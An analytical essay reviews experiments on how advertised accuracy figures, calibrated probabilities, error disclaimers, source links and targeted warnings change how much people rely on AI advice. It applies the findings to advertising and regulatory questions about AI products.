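An inflated accuracy figure causes a mistake when it leads someone to abandon a correct answer. In the first half of Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment, participants were right only about 54 percent of the time on their own, so switching to a model that was right 55 percent of the time did not lower their accuracy on average.

The result is different when the user is more accurate than the product, because deferring to it can add mistakes. Suppose a reviewer is right in 80 percent of yes-or-no cases and an AI tool in 65 percent, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 410 times, and the reviewer will be right in 280 of those. If a false accuracy figure makes the reviewer defer to the tool in another 5.5 percent of disagreements, regardless of who is right, the reviewer will make about eight more mistakes. That hardly matters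 for film recommendations, but a hospital network that made 100,000 such decisions a year would make about 800 more mistakes.

These experiments may understate the effect on customers. Most of them had participants answer before seeing the AI's answer, which gave them a position to defend. Someone who buys a detector because they can't recognize AI-written text has no such position. An inflated figure may also lead a customer to cancel another check entirely, which none of these experiments measured.

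### More honest probabilities

Some products give a probability with each answer instead of one overall accuracy rate. A system is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. For example, when a calibrated system forecasts an 80 percent chance of rain, it rains about 80 percent of the time. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people behave differently when the probabilities are better calibrated.

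In one task, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay. Each participant judged 20 cases, learned the outcome of each and rated their trust in the system. Calibration reduced the average gap between forecast and reality from about 9 percentage points to under 1 for rain, and from about 6 to under 1 for loans. It did not much change people's trust or the link between the forecasts and their decisions.

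The researchers then adjusted the displayed probabilities to allow for how people perceive them. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people react to "90 percent" as if it were 80 percent, the adjusted system displays 90 percent when the true chance is 80 percent. With this correction, people's decisions followed the calibrated forecasts more closely in both tasks.

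An advertiser could not use this finding to defend rounding 80 percent up to 90, because a buyer comparing two products would still see a false number. Nizri and colleagues also measured how closely people's decisions followed the forecasts, not whether people decided well. With only 30 to 35 people using each version, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from calibration. An average error of 6 to 9 points is also much smaller than Workado's exaggeration.

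### Learning which answers were wrong

Nizri and colleagues included a version in which the outcomes were random and unrelated to the forecasts. People gave it the lowest trust ratings, so 20 cases with known outcomes were enough for them to notice a useless system. A similar check would expose many exaggerated accuracy claims, provided the user knows the right answers. A tool that is 98 percent accurate has under a 1 percent chance of making three or more errors in 20 cases, while one that is 75 percent accurate has about a 91 percent chance.

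In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had psychology students answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four discussions, it was right every time for some students and wrong every time for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

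The table shows how often the chatbot changed the student's answer to the fifth question. The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, used a question that the student felt unsure about. The third, with 420 students, used one that the student had answered correctly and confidently, so the chatbot always argued for a wrong answer. The table leaves out students who saw only a one-line hint.

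| Experiment | Students learned the right answer after each question | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the answers trusted the unreliable chatbot much less, although it still persuaded most of them when they were unsure. Students who never learned the answers were not measurably more wary of the chatbot that had been wrong every time, since the gap between 38 and 48 percent could be chance. In the second experiment, these students rated the always-right chatbot as making fewer errors, so some had noticed a difference without acting on it.

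The third experiment is the strongest evidence because it randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. Unlike most chatbots, the one in this experiment tried to mislead people, and a product that makes unintentional errors might defend them less persuasively. But many customers are like the students who received no feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI about things they don't already know. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and a job application can be rejected for many reasons besides a bad cover letter.

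Users of a speech-to-text app can learn from experience that its advertised accuracy figure is false, because they know what they said. Customers of a detector of AI-written text can learn this less easily, because they rarely find out whether a person or an AI wrote the texts they check. They can use the product for a year and still have little besides the advertised figure to judge it by.

### What this means for materiality

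In the speed-dating experiments, people who heard a higher accuracy figure followed the same advice more often, which supports the FTC's presumption as it applies to consumers' conduct. The experiments provide no direct evidence about consumers' choices, because nobody had to buy anything. The effect on purchases could well be larger, since a buyer comparing two unfamiliar products may have only the sellers' figures to compare.

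A company contesting the presumption could cite some of the same research. Yin and colleagues found little difference between people who were told 60 percent, 70 percent or no figure, so a modest exaggeration at the low end may not change how people use a product. The students in Jones and colleagues' study trusted the chatbot from the start without hearing any accuracy figure, which left less room for an advertisement to increase their trust. But a seller that inflated 75 percent to 98 would have trouble using either finding, because it would have moved its figure from a range that made little difference in the speed-dating experiment to one that clearly did.

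The evidence also supports giving priority to products whose mistakes customers can't see. The FTC already tends to leave cheap products alone if buyers can easily judge them, and the feedback results suggest that ease of judging should count for more than price. A $49 detector can mislead a subscriber for longer than an expensive transcription system that makes obvious mistakes on the first day.

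None of these experiments tested an advertised accuracy figure for a modern chatbot. Jones and colleagues varied how often the chatbot was right. They note that earlier research on persuasion by language models had not systematically varied either stated or observed accuracy. In a closer test, researchers would tell some people that a chatbot was 75 percent accurate and others that it was 98 percent accurate, then let both groups use it for a month on questions they needed answered.

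## Whether warnings about errors change what users do

A high accuracy figure can lead people to follow an AI system's advice more often. A warning about errors should lead them to follow it less often, at least when the advice is wrong. Whether these warnings work matters because developers cite them in court and some regulators require them.

Blanchard and colleagues' review distinguishes three responses to an AI answer: doubting it, which means recognizing that it could be wrong or need checking; checking it against another source; and relying on it, which means letting it affect a decision. All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt.

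Doubting an answer, checking it and making a better decision don't always go together. Someone who asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether two medicines mix may doubt the answer but take both anyway because the pharmacy is closed. Another customer may check the leaflet and misread it. Some people also check without doubting. Chatbot users quoted in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) said they routinely checked calculations and references, even with a chatbot they usually trusted.

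A general warning can make users doubt a chatbot while they reasonably continue to rely on it as much as before. Suppose a user would get 60 percent of answers right alone and believes that a chatbot gets 95 percent right. After reading a warning, the user lowers that estimate to 85 percent. The user still has reason to prefer the chatbot's answer to every question, because the warning doesn't help identify the wrong ones. Checking would find them, but if one answer in 20 is wrong and each check takes five minutes, finding an error takes an average of 100 minutes. That much checking is worthwhile for drug doses but not for film trivia.

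### Trials of the standard notice

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's own notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three case descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could switch. The researchers randomly assigned students to see the feedback with or without a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students switched 15.9 percent of the time with the notice and 15.3 percent without it.

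The trial is weaker evidence than its title suggests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have roughly halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The researchers also wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched may not have been making a mistake. The trial therefore tested whether the notice made people follow AI less often, not whether it protected them against wrong answers.

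The warning also had little room to reduce these students' reliance on advice. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), they averaged 0.15, compared with about 0.30 in earlier research on advice. Other medical groups have been easier to mislead. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading AI explanations made 111 novice medical students significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly help them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned worse than those given error-free suggestions. The notice might have more effect on groups like these than on Kıyak's students, but neither trial compared people with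 and without a warning.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found a better result for disclaimers. They had 400 people answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, read advice generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. Half of the LSAT advice was wrong. One group saw plain advice. A second saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it, because the system might not know the full context. A third saw advice with the model's uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw advice that implied an answer without stating it.

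The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the LSAT questions when it differed from their own.

| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

The disclaimer was the only intervention that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice taken, with a p-value of 0.04. But Bo and colleagues made 36 such comparisons across the two tasks, and nearly two of those would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance even if no intervention worked. In the jar task, the disclaimer made people move less toward the advice but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

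In this experiment, people who saw the disclaimer followed wrong advice less often on the LSAT questions, but did not rate the advice as significantly less accurate. If anything, these results suggest that the disclaimer changed behavior more readily than awareness, although Blanchard and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior.

### Less trust, similar influence

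*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest attempt to measure people's trust in AI separately from its influence on their opinions. In the first experiment, with 603 Americans, most participants read a one-sided article, generated with ChatGPT, in favor of cutting taxes for corporations and high earners. Some first read a passage explaining that AI systems absorb human biases and invent claims. Others saw ChatGPT's standard notice after the article. Everyone then rated their agreement with statements about economics and their trust in AI-generated information.

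The explanatory passage lowered trust but did not measurably weaken the article's influence. The standard notice had no detectable effect on either. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who became more suspicious may not have known enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments.

In a second experiment, 620 people took part, and the article was followed by a correction saying that fact-checkers had found the article's evidence largely incorrect and listing criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence. Using the passage and the correction together worked better than using either alone, and left no influence that the researchers could distinguish from zero. A chatbot company can't correct an error it hasn't noticed, but it could send a correction to users who received an answer it later found to be false.

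*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with flattery. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human", much like the notice that Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires, had no detectable effect. A warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust in it, but did not significantly reduce users' belief that they were right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

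The warnings' effects on trust and influence may differ less than these experiments suggest. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, explicit warnings lowered the two measures of trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and users' belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the changes in trust were statistically significant, but all the effects were small, and the confidence intervals allow for a reduction of about 0.2 in that belief. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, the reduction in the article's influence from the explanatory passage alone just missed significance, and the researchers could not show that the correction worked better. Both studies provide stronger evidence against a large protective effect than against a small one.

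Trust may still matter a good deal. In an information search experiment, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right answer, and people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to. These are only correlations, and people who trust less may also know more. But a one-sentence warning under a text box probably changes trust far less than trust already varies from person to person. Even direct experience of errors often doesn't change it. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 percent of participants said that encountering hallucinations had left their trust unchanged.

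### Do disclaimers create overconfidence?

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) claims that disclaimers can backfire because users take them as a sign of honesty. Its 52 respondents, mostly male and highly educated, gave 378 sets of ratings on short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Each passage had no disclaimer, a disclaimer in small or bold text at the end, or a disclaimer banner at the top.

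The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. Average ratings on a five-point scale ranged from 3.12, for passages with no disclaimer, to 3.40. Without a disclaimer, the only sensible rating was 1. People were evidently answering some other question or choosing the middle of the scale, so their ratings are little evidence of what disclaimers do.

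Todkar also sees signs of "banner blindness", where people stop noticing a familiar warning. On the AI passages, the banner scored 3.11 for influence and no disclaimer scored 3.12, a difference too small to support a conclusion. The claim of overconfidence is based on open comments, including one from a respondent who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. The study did not measure whether people trusted wrong information more than they should have.

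A disclaimer could plausibly lead people to accept more wrong answers, since people often trust an adviser more for admitting a weakness. To test this, researchers would need to give large groups the same right and wrong answers, with and without a disclaimer, and compare how many wrong answers people accepted. Bo and colleagues did roughly this with logic questions, and people who saw the disclaimer accepted fewer wrong answers.

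### Sources and explanations

Source links make answers easier to check, so they could affect reliance without first making users suspicious. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, with 308 people and a fictional AI called Theta. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta answered four of them correctly, but participants didn't know that. Its answers came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither.

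| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources cut agreement with wrong answers by ten points without reducing agreement with right ones. But chatbots normally explain their answers, and adding sources to an explained answer cut agreement with wrong answers by only about six points.

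Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but ignored them. Even the people who opened a source usually got the question wrong, although the sources were generally accurate. They may also have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

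Sources also slow people down. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, people spent an average of 1.39 minutes per question with sources and 0.89 without. A larger risk is that a source may not support the answer, as sometimes happened with the legal research tools. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants took the presence of links as a sign of credibility, so users who don't open the links may trust a wrong answer more because it has them.

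Visible contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. In the Brazil example, Theta's wrong explanation gave the country 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, which is about half. People agreed with 70 percent of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83 percent of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations had contradictions, so the result depends on a few questions. A company could have its software highlight contradictions.

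### Warnings tied to known weak points

A company that has tested its transcription tool properly may know that the tool is less accurate when several people talk. Blanchard and colleagues consider warnings about such specific weaknesses more promising than general warnings that a product "can make mistakes". The main experiment they cite is in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023).

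Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Each person judged 30 items, either alone, with an AI, or with an AI and specific warnings. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only 3 of 10 items from two groups that were difficult for it, such as similar woodpeckers. People in the warnings group saw a message beside each difficult item that gave the AI's accuracy on that type or how often it confused two types.

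A targeted warning should lead users to throw away fewer right answers than a general one. A user who rejected every answer from the AI would avoid eight errors but throw away 22 right answers. Rejecting only the answers with warnings would still avoid seven of those errors and would throw away three right answers.

The warnings helped less than this suggests. They clearly helped people correct the AI's errors in only one of the six difficult groups, the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart without help, but many deferred to the AI when it gave a wrong answer without a warning. With the fake reviews, knowing that the AI was probably wrong didn't help people decide, perhaps because they had no better way of judging the review. The satellite images were easy enough that people caught most of the errors without a warning.

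Blanchard and colleagues overstate their result when they write that these warnings improved the handling of errors "across three domains". With the warnings, overall accuracy was significantly higher than without any AI in two of the three tasks, but it was not significantly higher than with the AI alone in any of them. With only about 25 people in each version of each task, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The warnings changed people's behavior on the woodpecker task, but not how much they said they trusted the AI in general.

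The usefulness of a targeted warning also depends on the testing behind it. If a company marks tax questions as risky and says nothing about pensions, users may assume the pension answers are safe. Cabrera and colleagues' results hint at this, since people who received warnings seemed to follow the AI more on the items without them. This helped them because the AI was right on 95 percent of those items.

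### Expressions of confidence

An AI system can also vary its wording with its confidence in each answer. Research summarized in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made users less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording. Blanchard and colleagues describe another study in which users became better at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones after researchers matched its explanations to its internal confidence.

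To be useful, a model's hedging has to match its risk of error. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 language models the same mental health cases, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. Many models answered the clinician much as a colleague would and gave everyone else simpler, more hedged advice. That may be sensible, because a patient can do more harm by acting on a bad answer. But a patient who sees hedging in every answer can't use it to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

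The highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment could also mislead users because it marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A model may assign a low probability to "large" because "big" would fit equally well, and a high probability to a false date. People who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after bad decisions about whether to follow the advice than after good ones.

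### The cost in rejected right answers

Any intervention that makes people follow AI less often will prevent some mistakes and cause others. The balance depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the user. Bo and colleagues set this rate at about half, but a good product will usually do better. If an AI is right on 95 percent of yes-or-no questions and a user on 80 percent, and their errors are unrelated, the AI will be right about 83 percent of the time when they disagree.

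The table applies the switching rates from the LSAT questions to 100 disagreements. A decision counts as good if the user switches to correct advice or rejects incorrect advice.

| Form of the advice | Good decisions if the AI is right in 50 | Good decisions if the AI is right in 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55 | 64 |
| With a disclaimer | 64 | 70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 57 | 53 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 61 | 59 |

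Highlighting helps slightly when the AI is right in half of disagreements and does considerable harm when it is right in 90 percent of them. Based on these rates, highlighting stops being worthwhile once the AI is right in more than about 56 percent of disagreements, and implied answers stop being worthwhile above about 70 percent. These estimates are rough because the declines in how often people followed correct advice were not statistically significant, and people might behave differently with an AI they knew to be better. The disclaimer appears to have no downside here only because people who saw it also followed slightly more of the correct advice, which may be due to chance.

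Users also reject correct answers outside these experiments, and this causes problems. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyzed students' conversations with ChatGPT while they worked on quizzes. In 46 attempts, students ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong, while in 13 they got it wrong by following an incorrect one. A stronger warning could easily have done those students more harm than good. In a hospital, however, one wrong dose can do more harm than the time staff waste rechecking many correct suggestions.

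### When the advertising contradicts the disclaimer

The company that posts a disclaimer usually also advertises the product. Blanchard and colleagues argue that marketing an AI tool as reliable can suppress the doubt that its disclaimer is meant to raise. This seems likely because stated accuracy figures affect how often people follow advice, but none of the experiments above tested a realistic advertisement and a disclaimer together.

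Three of them come close. Spearing and colleagues had some participants read a passage praising AI systems' access to knowledge and their makers' safeguards before the misleading article. The praise raised neither trust nor the article's influence. Todkar added phrases such as "experts recommend" to half the passages, and these did not raise trust either. Both results suggest general praise does little, perhaps because people already have an opinion of AI or recognize a sales pitch. Neither study included a specific figure like Workado's 98 percent.

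Cabrera and colleagues told everyone who used their AI that it was 90 percent accurate, although it was right on only 73 percent of the items they saw. Some then received specific warnings, which helped with the woodpeckers despite the inflated figure. But every group with an AI saw the same figure, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings would have worked better without it.

A direct test would need four groups using the same product. One would see an advertisement promising 98 percent accuracy, one a standard disclaimer, one both, and one neither. If the disclaimer reduced acceptance of wrong answers only among users who had not seen the advertisement, the advertisement would be canceling the warning. A regulator or court could use that result when deciding how much protection the disclaimer should give the company.

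### What happens outside the laboratory

Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of how customers respond when a company's or public body's own AI adviser makes errors in ordinary use. Most of the experiments above lasted about 10 to 15 minutes and used questions that participants had no personal reason to care about. Bo and colleagues had participants answer first, which many chatbot users don't do. Participants in the study by Spearing and colleagues read an article and had no chatbot to question.

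Warnings could become less effective over time. Bo and colleagues expect people to learn to ignore a notice that appears with every answer, and think it may work best for new or occasional users. They cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance. A classroom is closer to ordinary use, but the study can't show how customers respond after seeing the same banner for a year.

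Companies could test fairly cheaply whether warnings change what users do. A bank could show its chatbot's warning to a random half of customers for six months and compare how often each half opened the linked policy page, asked a follow-up question or later complained about a wrong answer. Staff could also review a sample of conversations for errors, to see whether customers checked more when the chatbot was wrong. Customers who didn't see the warning would need some other protection, such as quick correction of any errors staff found. An authority that requires a company to display a permanent warning, as Italy's did with DeepSeek, could ask for a trial comparing two versions of the warning, so that every user would still see one.
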